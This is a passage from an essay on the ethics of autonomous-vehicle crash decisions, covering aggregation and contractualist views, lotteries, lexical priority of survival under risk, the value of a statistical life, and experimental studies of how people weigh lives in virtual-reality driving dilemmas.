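Philosophers debated whether numbers should count long before anyone proposed a crash algorithm. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor (2006) describes the best-known case, from the philosopher John Taurek. Six people need a drug to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would give the drug to the five. Taurek denied that anyone has a duty to do so and favoured tossing a coin, which gives each of the six a 0.50 chance of survival. In his view, each of the five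 would lose one life, just as David would, and nobody would suffer the five losses combined.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued that equal concern for everybody favours the five. If there were one person on each side, their claims would balance, so adding a second person to one side ought to make some difference. Otherwise that person's claim would count for nothing. Leximin also favours the five, as it does in the trolley problem. But equal concern alone doesn't settle the question, because Taurek appealed to it too. He held that a policy of always saving the many fails to show equal concern, since it gives David no chance.

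Scanlon's argument is part of contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They may object only on behalf of a single person, usually themselves. A million people with headaches therefore can't combine their complaints to outweigh that of one person who would otherwise die. Like maximin, contractualism protects individuals from large groups, but it gives much more weight to how much each person stands to gain or lose.

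That difference matters in the last row of the first table. The passenger gains 0.001 from braking, and each pedestrian gains 0.45 from swerving. Each pedestrian therefore has a claim 450 times as strong as the passenger's, and the car should swerve even if we don't add anyone's claims together. This is a serious problem for Leben, because a person can reject his algorithm's choice without believing that the number of people at risk should count.

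Numbers matter when the individual claims are closer in strength. Derek Parfit thought Scanlon should drop his ban on combining different people's complaints. A person in a large group can reasonably object that a principle gives too little weight to the many others who would bear the same burden. If people can make this objection, contractualism no longer rules out aggregation, though a principle must still be one that everyone could accept.

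Alastair Norcross goes further and defends full aggregation, on which enough headaches can outweigh a death. One argument for this uses a long series of comparisons. Preventing one death seems less important than preventing a great many injuries that are only slightly less bad, and preventing those seems less important than preventing far more injuries that are slightly milder still. If the series continues down to headaches and "more important" carries over from each step to the next, then preventing enough headaches is more important than preventing one death. Norcross also points to speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives, but most people don't think it is wrong to keep a higher one for convenience.

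Someone can avoid the conclusion about headaches by rejecting one of the steps, but each looks plausible on its own. The comparison with the speed limit is easier to reject, because nearly everybody who bears the extra risk also gets the faster journeys. Each driver can therefore accept the limit for their own sake, whereas the person who dies in the headache case gets nothing in return.

Limited aggregation is meant to let the five outweigh David without letting headaches outweigh a life. On Alex Voorhoeve's version, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A decision-maker then adds up the claims that pass this test and chooses the side with the greater total. Losing a leg might pass the test against losing a life, so enough lost legs could outweigh one death, but a headache would never pass.

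Voorhoeve's view fits many people's judgements better than either extreme, but somebody has to decide how close in strength competing claims must be for the weaker ones to count. It also leaves open how to measure a claim when a loss is only possible. Suppose a rescue system can either save one person from certain death or remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from each of 10,000 people. If the risk reduces the strength of each claim, each of the 10,000 has at most a thousandth of the claim of someone facing certain death, which is presumably too weak to count. The system then saves the one person, and about ten others die. If each claim instead counts at the full strength of a death, the ten likely victims outweigh the one.

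### Judging before or after the risk is run

Contractualists disagree on this question. On the ex ante view, each person's objection depends on their chances beforehand, while on the ex post view it depends on the losses people turn out to suffer. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes the ex ante view as one on which we satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on the expected value a policy gives the claimant in advance.

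Suppose hospital software must order one of two drugs for a million patients, all of whom will die without treatment. The first drug saves everyone but leaves each patient with a permanent limp. The second has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of killing each patient and cures the rest. Most patients would probably accept that risk to avoid a lifelong limp. Before anyone is treated, then, the second drug looks better for every patient, and nobody has a reason to object.

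But the expected number of deaths is ten, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. After the treatment, about ten families will be able to say that their relative would have lived with the other drug. Each of these losses is far worse than any one person's limp. If an ex post contractualist may not add claims together, they have to choose the first drug.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach and discusses a similar choice between vaccines. The ex ante view makes it possible, in the words of his subtitle, "to count the numbers without aggregating". If David and the five had to choose a policy before learning which of them would need the whole supply, saving the five would give each of them a five-in-six chance of survival. Each could prefer that policy out of self-interest, without adding one person's claim to another's.

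*On Ex Ante Contractualism* disputes this, arguing that Frick's view contains a hidden appeal to aggregation and that contractualists should judge risks ex post. The drug example partly supports this charge. Each patient's risk is one in 100,000 because about ten patients in a million will die, so a patient who multiplies the harm of death by that risk is weighing ten deaths against nearly a million cures. Frick can answer that each patient makes this calculation about their own life, which is true as long as nobody knows who will die.

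The ex ante view's verdict can change once someone knows who will die. Suppose the second drug is now safe for everyone except one patient, whose records show that it will certainly kill her. Her objection is as strong as an objection can be, so the view forbids the drug, even though it allowed the drug when ten deaths were expected. Defenders can reply that sacrificing a particular person is different from offering everyone a good gamble. This reply has some force, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on whether anyone has looked at the records.

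The ex post view has the opposite difficulty. If the first drug caused a month of pain instead of a limp, many people would still prefer it to ten deaths. But the same reasoning applies to vaccines, flights and road deliveries, which will almost certainly kill someone if enough people take part. Without aggregation, even a very large benefit to everyone else can't justify one death, so an ex post contractualist would have to object to most ordinary activities.

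*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, "objective ex ante contractualism", which discounts complaints by the objective risk instead of the risk as it appears to the person choosing. Suppose an undetectable gene makes the second drug fatal, and ten of the million patients carry it. As far as the hospital knows, each patient's risk is one in 100,000, but the ten carriers are certain to die, so their complaints count in full. If the drug's effect were truly random, each of the million complaints would be small.

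This gives the patient with the damning records the same standing as the ten with the hidden gene, which seems an improvement, but it would be very hard to build into a car. Leben's estimates come from accident records and reflect only what the car can detect about a pedestrian. The strength of the pedestrian's bones, which the car can't detect, may already determine whether the impact will be fatal, but the car still has to act on the estimate.

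Emergencies also lack the feature that made the second drug attractive. Frick describes some cases as "competitive at the ex ante stage", meaning that people's interests already conflict before the risk is run. The braking-or-swerving case is one of these. When the car has to act, the passenger wants it to brake and the pedestrians want it to swerve. But the conflict may disappear if we consider people's interests when the manufacturer writes the software. People who expect to spend equal time in each of the three positions would all choose swerving, which gives them the better average chance of survival. Someone who is always a passenger would still choose braking. The result therefore depends greatly on how early we assess people's interests, and the ex ante view doesn't specify when to do so.

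### Giving people chances by lottery

If the car tosses Taurek's coin, braking on heads and swerving on tails, the passenger's chance of survival before the toss is (0.98 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.69, and each pedestrian's is (0.50 + 0.95) ÷ 2, or about 0.73. The lowest chance is 0.69, which is higher than if the car always braked or always swerved. The lottery that raises the lowest chance the most has the car brake about 53% of the time, which gives all three people a chance of about 0.71.

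Leben's algorithm randomises only when it has no other way to break a tie. If the goods it distributes are chances of survival, it should randomise in most emergencies where people's interests conflict. Leben could reply that only people's chances once the car has acted matter, but he would then need a reason to count the uncertainty of the crash and not that of the random choice.

Lotteries become harder to defend when one rescue is much more likely to work than another. Katharina Rasmussen, whose work Keeling cites, extended the debate to cases where the probability of success varies as well as the number of people. She argues that both coin tosses and weighted lotteries then make probabilities count in a problematic way. Suppose a rescue robot can reach only one of two people. It is certain to save the first if it tries, but has only a 0.01 chance of saving the second. To give both the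 same chance of survival, it must go to the second person about 99% of the time. Each then has a chance of just under 0.01, and the robot almost always lets someone die whom it could certainly have saved. A maximin rule that allowed lotteries would require the robot to act this way.

Flipping a fair coin avoids that result, but it still sends the robot on a nearly hopeless rescue half the time. The philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López holds that choices between different numbers of people have the same structure as choices between different probabilities of rescue. If so, anyone who follows Taurek in refusing to prefer saving five people to saving one will struggle to explain why the robot should choose the rescue more likely to succeed. That seems a good reason to give the number of people at risk some weight.

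### The car's choice under each view

Swerving instead of braking lowers the passenger's chance of survival by 0.58 (from 0.98 to 0.40) and raises each pedestrian's by 0.45. The second column of the table gives each view's choice in the original case, and the third gives its choice with 98 more pedestrians who have the same chances as the first two.

| View | 2 pedestrians | 100 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
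| Full aggregation | Swerve: 0.70 expected deaths against 1.02 | Swerve: 5.60 against 50.02 |
| Limited aggregation, if 0.45 is close enough to 0.58 | Swerve: claims of 0.90 against 0.58 | Swerve: 45 against 0.58 |
| Limited aggregation, if it is not | Brake | Brake |
| Ex ante contractualism, judged during the emergency | Brake: 0.58 is the strongest claim | Brake |
| Maximin | Brake: lowest chance of 0.50 against 0.40 | Brake |
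| Taurek's coin | Either, by coin toss | Either, by coin toss |
| Lowest chance that anyone dies, fates linked | Brake: 0.51 against 0.62 | Brake: 0.51 against 0.62 |
| Lowest chance that anyone dies, fates independent | Swerve: 0.64 against 0.76 | Swerve: 0.998 against nearly 1 |

On the limited view, the pedestrians' claims count only if each is strong enough relative to the passenger's. Each is 78% as strong, so the car swerves if the designer sets the threshold below 78%. A higher threshold would be strange, because Voorhoeve's restriction is meant to exclude minor claims such as headaches, and a pedestrian who stands to lose a nearly 50% chance of living has the same kind of claim as the passenger.

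Ex ante contractualism and maximin recommend the same action in this table, but they can disagree in other cases. If the passenger's chance of survival under braking were 0.60 instead of 0.98, swerving would lower it by only 0.20. A pedestrian would then have the strongest claim, so a car following ex ante contractualism would swerve, while one following maximin would still brake.

The last two rows apply one simple ex post rule without aggregation, which treats one death as just as bad as many. The number of people at risk still matters indirectly, since more people in danger usually makes it more likely that somebody dies. But with a hundred pedestrians whose fates are independent, a death is almost certain whatever the car does, so the rule barely distinguishes five or six deaths from fifty.

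## Can survival come before everything when every action carries some risk?

Every car trip puts somebody at a small risk of death for the sake of something less important than a life, though few trips involve a choice between a passenger and two pedestrians. Suppose a drive to buy a cake has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. If survival has lexical priority over time, comfort and money, no cake, however good, could justify that risk, so the car shouldn't make the trip. If it did, it would have to drive very slowly, because each cut in speed makes a fatal collision with a pedestrian slightly less likely.

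Staying at home can be risky too. Somebody who never goes out may run short of food or miss a hospital appointment, and a survival rule could then justify sending the car out. But it would still rule out the many trips that, like the one for cake, protect nobody's life, because the pedestrian is always safer if the car stays where it is.

### Asking people what they will accept

Leben gives a similar example, in which a robot shop assistant refuses to sell a customer cigarettes because the sale would lower the customer's chance of survival by 0.00004%, or four in ten million. He uses the example to criticize the simple rule "don't harm humans", but a robot running his own ethics engine would also refuse if it had only the default values. Those values put primary goods such as life and health ahead of secondary goods such as smoking and air travel.

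Leben's remedy is to let people change the defaults for themselves. If a customer prefers smoking to long-term health, the engine adopts that ranking and sells the cigarettes. Air passengers also accept a risk for the sake of something else. Leben cites 210 deaths among three billion passengers in 2013, or about seven in 100 million. (He prints this as a percentage without converting it, which makes it a hundred times too small.) He probably wouldn't fly if the chance of dying were 1%, but he thinks someone who did would be foolish at worst, not immoral.

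Before accepting a customer's consent, the robot has to check that nobody is forcing them to agree, that they aren't a child, drunk or cognitively impaired, and that they know enough about what they are choosing. The checks become stricter as the possible loss grows. A true-or-false question about lung disease might be enough for cigarettes, whereas someone who wants a robot to tattoo a spider across their whole face might have to complete a waiting period and an online course.

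This works well when the person who takes the risk also gets the benefit and there is time to ask. A passenger could choose between a fast route and a safe one before setting off, but the car can't ask pedestrians in advance because it doesn't know whom it will meet, and Leben accepts that it will almost never have time to ask before a collision. The engine therefore uses its defaults, which put the pedestrian's survival ahead of the passenger's cake. Consent lets the robot sell cigarettes, but it doesn't let the car drive, because every trip carries some risk to pedestrians who haven't been asked.

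Leben's procedure also accepts implied agreement, so he might say that people who walk beside a road accept the risk from cars. But someone who must cross the road to get to work has little choice, and a small child would fail his test of competence. He could instead appeal to mobility, which he lists among the conditions for opportunity. Since his engine already trades opportunity against survival, it could allow the trip, but survival would no longer come first.

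### Putting a price on small risks

A government that builds a road can't ask everyone who will use it what risk they would accept, so economists estimate this with the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This doesn't mean that any of them would sell their life for that amount. The US Coast Guard explains that its figure of $13.2 million is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks, such as $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

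US agencies don't all use the same figure. The US Department of Transportation has issued guidance since 1993 and announced in 2013 that it would update its figure every year for changes in prices and real incomes, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*. Its figure for 2015 was $9.6 million (*Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*). The Coast Guard's $13.2 million dates from May 2024, and yearly updates have probably raised the department's figure since.

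The Environmental Protection Agency had valued a life at about $11.7 million, but in January 2026 it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine-particle and ozone pollution, saying the estimates were too uncertain. Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life* reported critics' complaint that this valued lives at zero and the agency's reply that it wasn't ignoring the health effects. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act never required the agency to weigh industry's costs against a money value for health. But a limit that permits some harmful pollution trades some health for lower costs, whether or not anyone puts a money value on health.

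Many estimates come from wages. Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, says the official figure is based on the extra pay that workers accept for jobs with a higher risk of death. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,320 a year more than a similar but safer job, its workers accept $13.2 million in extra pay per expected death. Researchers also look at what people pay for safer products, or ask them in surveys. The wage method assumes that workers know the risks and could find other work. It may also underestimate the figure for everyone else, since people who mind danger least are more likely to take dangerous jobs.

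With such a figure, a car can compare safety with time. In the earlier example, the car chooses between a forty-minute route and a twenty-minute route that adds a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At $13.2 million per expected death, the extra risk costs $132. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the fast route saves only $6.67, so the car takes the slow one, just as it would if survival had lexical priority. But if the extra risk is below about one in two million, a car using the official value takes the fast route, while a car that gives survival lexical priority still takes the slow one.

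One objection is that willingness to pay depends on income. If a rich person would pay $300 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk and a poor person would pay $30, their statistical lives are valued at $30 million and $3 million. A car that used these separate values would accept ten times as much risk to the poor person for the same benefit. Goodall notes that government agencies rarely adjust the figure for particular groups, which avoids this result. But with a single figure, a safety feature that costs $100 and removes a 1-in-100,000 risk passes the agencies' test even though the poor person would rather keep the money.

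Using one value for every life doesn't remove the effect of income if the value of time still varies. Goodall says that the department sets the value of time as a percentage of income. If a car did this for each passenger, it would accept an extra risk of about one in two million to save twenty minutes for a passenger whose time is valued at $20 an hour, and about one in 200,000 for one whose time is valued at $200. Pedestrians would face ten times the extra risk because the passenger was richer.

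The official value is also a poor substitute for consent. Suppose the fast route adds a one-in-ten-million risk of death for a pedestrian, which costs $1.32 at the official rate. The passenger could pay the pedestrian that amount and still be $5.35 better off, but the pedestrian gets nothing. A worker in a dangerous job at least receives a higher wage. The lack of compensation matters less if everyone spends about as much time riding as walking, since the risks and benefits then roughly even out, but someone who never rides in a car gets only the risk.

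The figure also doesn't depend on how the risk is spread. Exposing 100,000 people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death means one expected death, and so does exposing ten people to a one-in-ten risk. Both cost $13.2 million, though the second seems much less fair. The official value also implies that each of the ten should accept $1.32 million for a one-in-ten chance of dying, but there's no reason to infer that from what people will pay to avoid tiny risks. The figure therefore suits ordinary driving much better than the braking-or-swerving case, where people's chances of death are around one half.

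### How likely must a death be?

A designer who still wants survival to come first could give it lexical priority only when the risk is large enough. Philosophers have examined this idea for absolute moral prohibitions. The main example in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) is a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person has to decide how sure of the skier's guilt they must be before they shoot.

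Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the difficulty affects every form of lexical priority. If even the smallest risk to life takes priority, the car can never drive. If only certain death takes priority, the rule will hardly ever apply, because a car's estimates never reach certainty. The remaining option is a threshold. Risks above it take priority over everything else, and a large enough benefit can justify risks below it.

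Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a car has two errands to run. Each has a 0.8-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, so the car is allowed to run either one if the benefit is large enough. But the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is almost 1.6 in a million, which is above the threshold, so the car is not allowed to run both.

This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is acceptable to do A whether or not you do B, and acceptable to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be acceptable to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one action changes the effect of the other. For example, cutting either the red wire or the blue wire might defuse a bomb, but cutting both might set it off. The errands aren't like this, because running one doesn't make the other more dangerous.

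Rescue robots would have the reverse problem. Suppose saving a life takes priority over protecting property whenever the chance of success is above one in a million. A robot could search two collapsed buildings, with a 0.8-in-a-million chance of finding a survivor in each, or spend the time protecting valuable property. Neither search takes priority on its own, because each is below the threshold. But if the robot treats the two searches as one operation, their combined chance is above the threshold, and it must search the buildings and leave the property unprotected.

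Another way to limit absolute rules is the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm. It might excuse a driver who doesn't intend to hit anyone. But it doesn't help a survival rule, which counts every reduction in somebody's chance of living, whatever the driver or designer intended. Huemer adds that the doctrine doesn't solve the problem of risk even for intended harm, because someone may intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent.

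### Limits on a whole policy

The obvious reply to the two-errands example is to apply the threshold to the whole sequence. The car could run the first errand but would have to refuse the second, because the two together would be too risky. This seems reasonable for two errands, but Huemer objects that it becomes absurd for a policy covering many actions, such as a criminal justice system. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk, they will almost certainly convict somebody innocent over millions of trials.

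The same happens with a fleet of cars. If the fleet makes a billion trips a year and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, it will cause about 100 deaths a year. To keep the yearly chance of even one death below one in a million, each trip's risk would have to be below one in a million billion. A company that made only 1,000 trips a year could allow a risk of one in a billion on each. Identical cars on the same street could then face very different limits because one belonged to a larger fleet, and a company could relax its limit by splitting in two.

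Regulators could instead cap the number of deaths per billion kilometres. The limit wouldn't depend on the size of the company, and it seems a sensible way to regulate cars. But it doesn't give survival lexical priority, because it allows a predictable number of deaths for the sake of everyone's journeys.

Limiting the risk to each individual might help. For example, a fleet could operate as long as nobody's yearly risk of dying in a collision with one of its cars was above one in a million. In a country of 300 million people, that would permit up to 300 expected deaths a year. Huemer objects that such a limit can favour a much worse action if its victims are chosen at random. In his wartime example, the limit is a 10% risk of violating any one person's rights. A soldier could end the war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he could have a computer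 pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, along with its million civilians. The limit forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

No road policy is likely to be that extreme. Still, a limit on individual risk needs something else to restrict the total number of deaths, and it can fail when one person is exposed to risk repeatedly. Two trips past the same house might each stay below the resident's limit but together exceed it.

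### Leaving out the smallest risks

Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) uses decision theory to defend lexical priority, and Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* develops his approach. Smith gives each outcome a pair of numbers, such as (−1, 0) for a death and (0, −1) for a headache. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, so one death is worse than any number of headaches, but a doctor can still compare risks of death. If one drug carries a 20% chance of death and another a 1% chance, their first numbers are −0.20 and −0.01, so the doctor chooses the second drug. If death were treated as infinitely bad, both risks would be infinitely bad too, and the doctor would have no reason to choose the safer drug.

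Using pairs of numbers alone still rules out driving. In Smith's example, someone considers driving to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend with a headache, and the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody. The drive's first number is slightly below zero, so staying at home is still better. The second step is therefore to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some small threshold, say one in five million. The drive then scores (0, 0), which beats leaving the friend with a headache at (0, −1).

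But the result now depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Smith imagines someone picking a pill at random for a friend from a pile of ten million, of which ten are deadly and the rest cure headaches. If "the friend takes a deadly pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each deadly pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and all ten drop out of the calculation. If the harmless pills are separate outcomes too, every outcome drops out, leaving nothing to calculate. Lee-Stronach prevents this last result by ignoring only outcomes that are improbable compared with the action's most likely outcome, but Smith shows that a finer description can still change the choice. In *Deontological decision theory*, a thesis on the same problems, Barrington (2022) also argues that ignoring even extremely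 remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally.

This would be a practical problem for a car, because its software makes decisions many times a second. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute trip involves 6,000 decisions. If the trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody and the risk is evenly spread, each decision carries a risk of one in six billion. A car that ignored risks below one in five million would count the trip's risk when planning the route but ignore it in every decision during the drive.

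Smith's own solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, rather than merely improbable ones. If a sober driver in a working car has a fatal accident on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as a sudden loss of consciousness. If someone picks a deadly pill at random from a pile, no special explanation is needed, however large the pile. The friend's risk therefore counts whether we describe the deadly pills together or separately.

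This solves the problem of description, but abnormality can be a poor guide to danger. Suppose random noise makes a car's camera miss a pedestrian on one trip in a billion, while its brakes fail on one trip in a million. The camera's error may need no explanation beyond chance, but the brake failure clearly needs one. Smith's approach could then let the designer ignore the risk of brake failure but not the risk of camera error, which can't be right when the brakes are a thousand times more likely to fail.

 

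Huemer's alternative is to give up lexical priority, assign life a large but finite weight W, and multiply W by the probability of death, much as Google's patent does. If W is $13.2 million, a 0.8-in-a-million risk of death on each errand costs $10.56. If each errand is worth $15, the car may run either or both, since the two together cost $21.12 and are worth $30. Dividing the trip into smaller steps doesn't change the total.

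The drawback of this approach is that enough small benefits can outweigh a life. At $15 each, 880,000 errands would balance one death. People already accept something close to this when they drive for cake, though it sounds callous, and a designer who finds the rate too low can raise W. A designer could also use a finite weight for ordinary driving and switch to a survival rule once a serious collision is likely. That switch would again depend on a threshold, with some of the same problems, but the car would cross it much less often.

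### A dog or a small risk to a person

Lexical priority is more attractive when the lesser good is an animal's life. Suppose a dog runs into the road. The car will certainly kill the dog unless it swerves, which carries a 5% chance of injuring a cyclist. Leben ranks humans above animals and counts an animal's welfare only when no human stands to lose any primary good. Health is a primary good, so his engine would keep the car on course and kill the dog.

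On a value scale, the answer depends on the injury and on the value given to the dog's life. Goodall lists official values for injuries, based on $9.6 million for a death. In this table, the designer has set the dog's life at an arbitrary $10,000. The last column gives the probability of injury at which the two actions are equally bad.

| Possible harm to the cyclist | Value | Cost of a 5% risk | Point of indifference |
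|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury, such as a superficial cut | $28,800 | $1,440 | 35% |
| Serious injury, such as an open fracture of the upper arm | $1.0 million | $50,000 | 1% |
| Critical injury, such as a ruptured liver | $5.7 million | $285,000 | 0.18% |
| Death | $9.6 million | $480,000 | 0.10% |

With a 5% risk of a superficial cut, the car swerves and saves the dog. With a 5% risk of any of the other harms, it stays on course, as Leben's engine does. If the dog were valued at $100 instead, every point of indifference would be a hundred times lower, but the car would still swerve if the risk to the cyclist were small enough. Under lexical priority no risk is small enough, so the car would kill the dog to spare the cyclist even a one-in-a-billion risk of a cut.

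Many people would probably agree with Leben that avoiding a 5% chance of serious injury to a person should come before protecting an animal, but disagree if the risk were a one-in-a-billion chance of a scratch. His ordering treats both risks the same way, which on a real road would leave animals with almost no protection. Even gentle braking for a squirrel slightly raises the risk of a rear-end collision, so a car following his ordering would run the squirrel over.

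## How do people weigh lives when the outcome is uncertain?

Leben's engine puts every human before every animal, and researchers can test whether people do the same. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 volunteers in a virtual car driving down a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of fog, one in each lane, and the volunteer had to choose which to hit. Volunteers could change lanes with the arrow keys until the car was about 15 metres from the obstacles. The car couldn't brake, and the screen went black just before the impact.

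The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each volunteer made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. The researchers excluded one person who had misunderstood the task and three whose choices went against the researchers' model's predictions more than half the time, which left 909 choices for each time limit. Excluding those three makes the model look slightly more accurate.

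### How choices become a value of life

The researchers used logistic regression, which predicts how likely someone is to pick one of two options. The probability of picking an option is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−X), where X is that option's score. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

The researchers' "obstacle model" gives each obstacle a number, or coefficient. To find the chance that the car ends up in the left lane, the model subtracts the left-hand obstacle's coefficient from the right-hand one's, then makes small corrections for the starting lane and any general preference for one side. The coefficients are those that best fit the choices people made, and the researchers interpret them as values of life. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the coefficient was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers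 will spare the boy 65.5% of the time.

They compared this with two other models. The pairing model has a separate number for each possible pair of obstacles, and the cluster model has one for each of five categories: empty lane, objects, animals, humans, and groups of humans or animals. To measure accuracy, they fitted each model to nine-tenths of the choices, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every choice once.

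| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Only the pairing model allows circular preferences. In the slow condition, it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat. No value-of-life scale can reproduce that, because a scale puts everything in a single order. Since the obstacle model still did slightly better, Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that a single scale was enough to describe people's choices. But the 909 choices were spread over 153 pairs, or about six per pair, so the pairing model had very little data on each. A larger experiment might reveal real circular preferences that this one couldn't distinguish from chance.

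The cluster model treats a boy and a man as equal, so when the choice is between them, its prediction depends only on the lanes. It still did almost as well as the model with a number for each obstacle, so most of the 91% accuracy must come from people ranking humans above animals and animals above objects. The researchers had hypothesized that differences within a category, such as age, would improve the predictions, but they had to reject this. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) lists a preference for the young among the study's findings. The coefficients do point that way, but using them barely improved the predictions.

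The sharp divisions between categories look much like lexical priority. Peter König, one of the experimenters, reports in *Ethische Fragen künstlicher intelligenter Systeme am Beispiel von autonomen Fahrzeugen* that drivers nearly always spared a human over an animal, but that adding an animal to one side affected their choice between humans. Lexical priority allows for this, since an animal can break a tie between people. However, the car was certain to hit any obstacle it reached, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same drivers would have accepted a one-in-a-billion risk of scratching a cyclist to save a dog.

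### Why these values can't be multiplied by risks

A designer could perhaps multiply each person's probability of death by their fitted coefficient. The boy's coefficient is 1.30 times the man's, so the car would then expose the boy to a 10% risk of death to avoid any risk above 13% to the man.

But the ratio has no fixed meaning. The model uses only differences between coefficients, so adding 3 to all of them would leave its predictions unchanged. The boy's coefficient would then be 5.76 and the man's 5.12, and the ratio would fall to about 1.13. The empty lane doesn't provide a natural zero, even though hitting nothing kills no one, because its coefficient depends on how often people steered into an obstacle by mistake when the other lane was free.

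The fitted differences also depend on how consistently people chose. If every driver valued a boy's life only slightly more than a man's and never pressed the wrong key, they would all spare the boy, and the fitted difference would be enormous.

Time pressure shows this effect. In trials with an empty lane, drivers hit the only obstacle 12.0% of the time when they had one second, compared with 2.8% when they had four. The range of the coefficients also fell by half. Rushed drivers may have had less definite preferences or just made more mistakes, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Either way, it would be strange to infer from the narrower range that lives had become more equal in value.

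Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment in which other drivers did even worse under pressure. The 32 participants had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When one side was clear and five pedestrians stood on the other, only 62.5% spared the five. A value of life fitted to those decisions would partly reflect reaction times.

To measure how much more people value one life than another, researchers have to vary a quantity, such as the number of victims or the size of the risk. For example, someone who is indifferent between a 30% risk of death for a child and a 45% risk for an adult weights the child's life 1.5 times as heavily as the adult's.

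### Numbers and ages

Sütfeld and colleagues describe a survey by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2008) in which people chose between road-safety measures that cost the same but differed in how many people they would save, how old those people were, and whether they were pedestrians or drivers. The number of life-years saved mattered more to respondents than the number of lives. They also valued pedestrians above drivers of the same age, perhaps because drivers have chosen a risk that pedestrians haven't.

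Counting life-years could change the choice between braking and swerving. Suppose the passenger can expect to live another 50 years and each pedestrian another 30. The expected loss from braking is 0.02 × 50 + 2 × 0.50 × 30 = 31 life-years, and the expected loss from swerving is 0.60 × 50 + 2 × 0.05 × 30 = 33. A car that minimized lost life-years would brake, although swerving means fewer expected deaths. If the passenger and the pedestrians were the same age, it would swerve.

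People usually spare the larger group when the groups differ only in size. In a virtual-reality experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues, which König also presents, 189 drivers had to hit either one adult or several. Seven drivers hit the larger group when it contained two people, twelve when it contained four, and seven when it contained six. When the single adult stood on the pavement and the others stood in the road, drivers needed a slightly larger difference in numbers before they would hit the single adult. The simple rule that best described their choices was that they would mount the pavement to save three people but not to save two.

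The same drivers spared younger people rather than older ones. They also spared a kneeling adult rather than a standing one, and may have done so because they were considering how badly each would be hurt, even though nobody had told them to.

The largest set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey that showed people simple drawings of unavoidable crashes and collected millions of responses. According to *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), its strongest effects were preferences for humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. People also favoured women over men, pedestrians over the car's passengers, and those who obeyed the law, had higher social status or were physically fit. They slightly preferred leaving the car on its course.

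Because a drawing on a screen is very different from driving towards somebody, Sütfeld and colleagues presented similar dilemmas in several ways. In their first study, 43 people wore a headset and 42 used an ordinary screen, and everyone saw both realistic scenes and plain text. A second study put 93 people in virtual reality and varied the realism and the time available. Across these conditions, people saved children in about 90% of cases, old people in about 10%, and women in about 60%. The format made little difference by comparison, although people in the second study valued the elderly more when they saw realistic scenes.

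This is reassuring, because format can matter a lot in other dilemmas. Pucci and Gagliardi report an experiment in which only 20% of people surveyed approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others, but 70% did it in virtual reality. Choosing a lane may be less sensitive to presentation because it doesn't require anyone to push a person. Still, the agreement between text and virtual reality shows only that people choose similarly in two artificial settings where they know nobody will die.

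### When both sides face a risk

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, recruited Americans online and asked them to program their own car for an emergency in a tunnel. Five pedestrians would suddenly cross the road, and the car could either hit the wall, endangering its driver, or carry on into the pedestrians. The instructions stated the chance of serious injury, including death, to the driver if the car hit the wall and to the pedestrians if it hit them.

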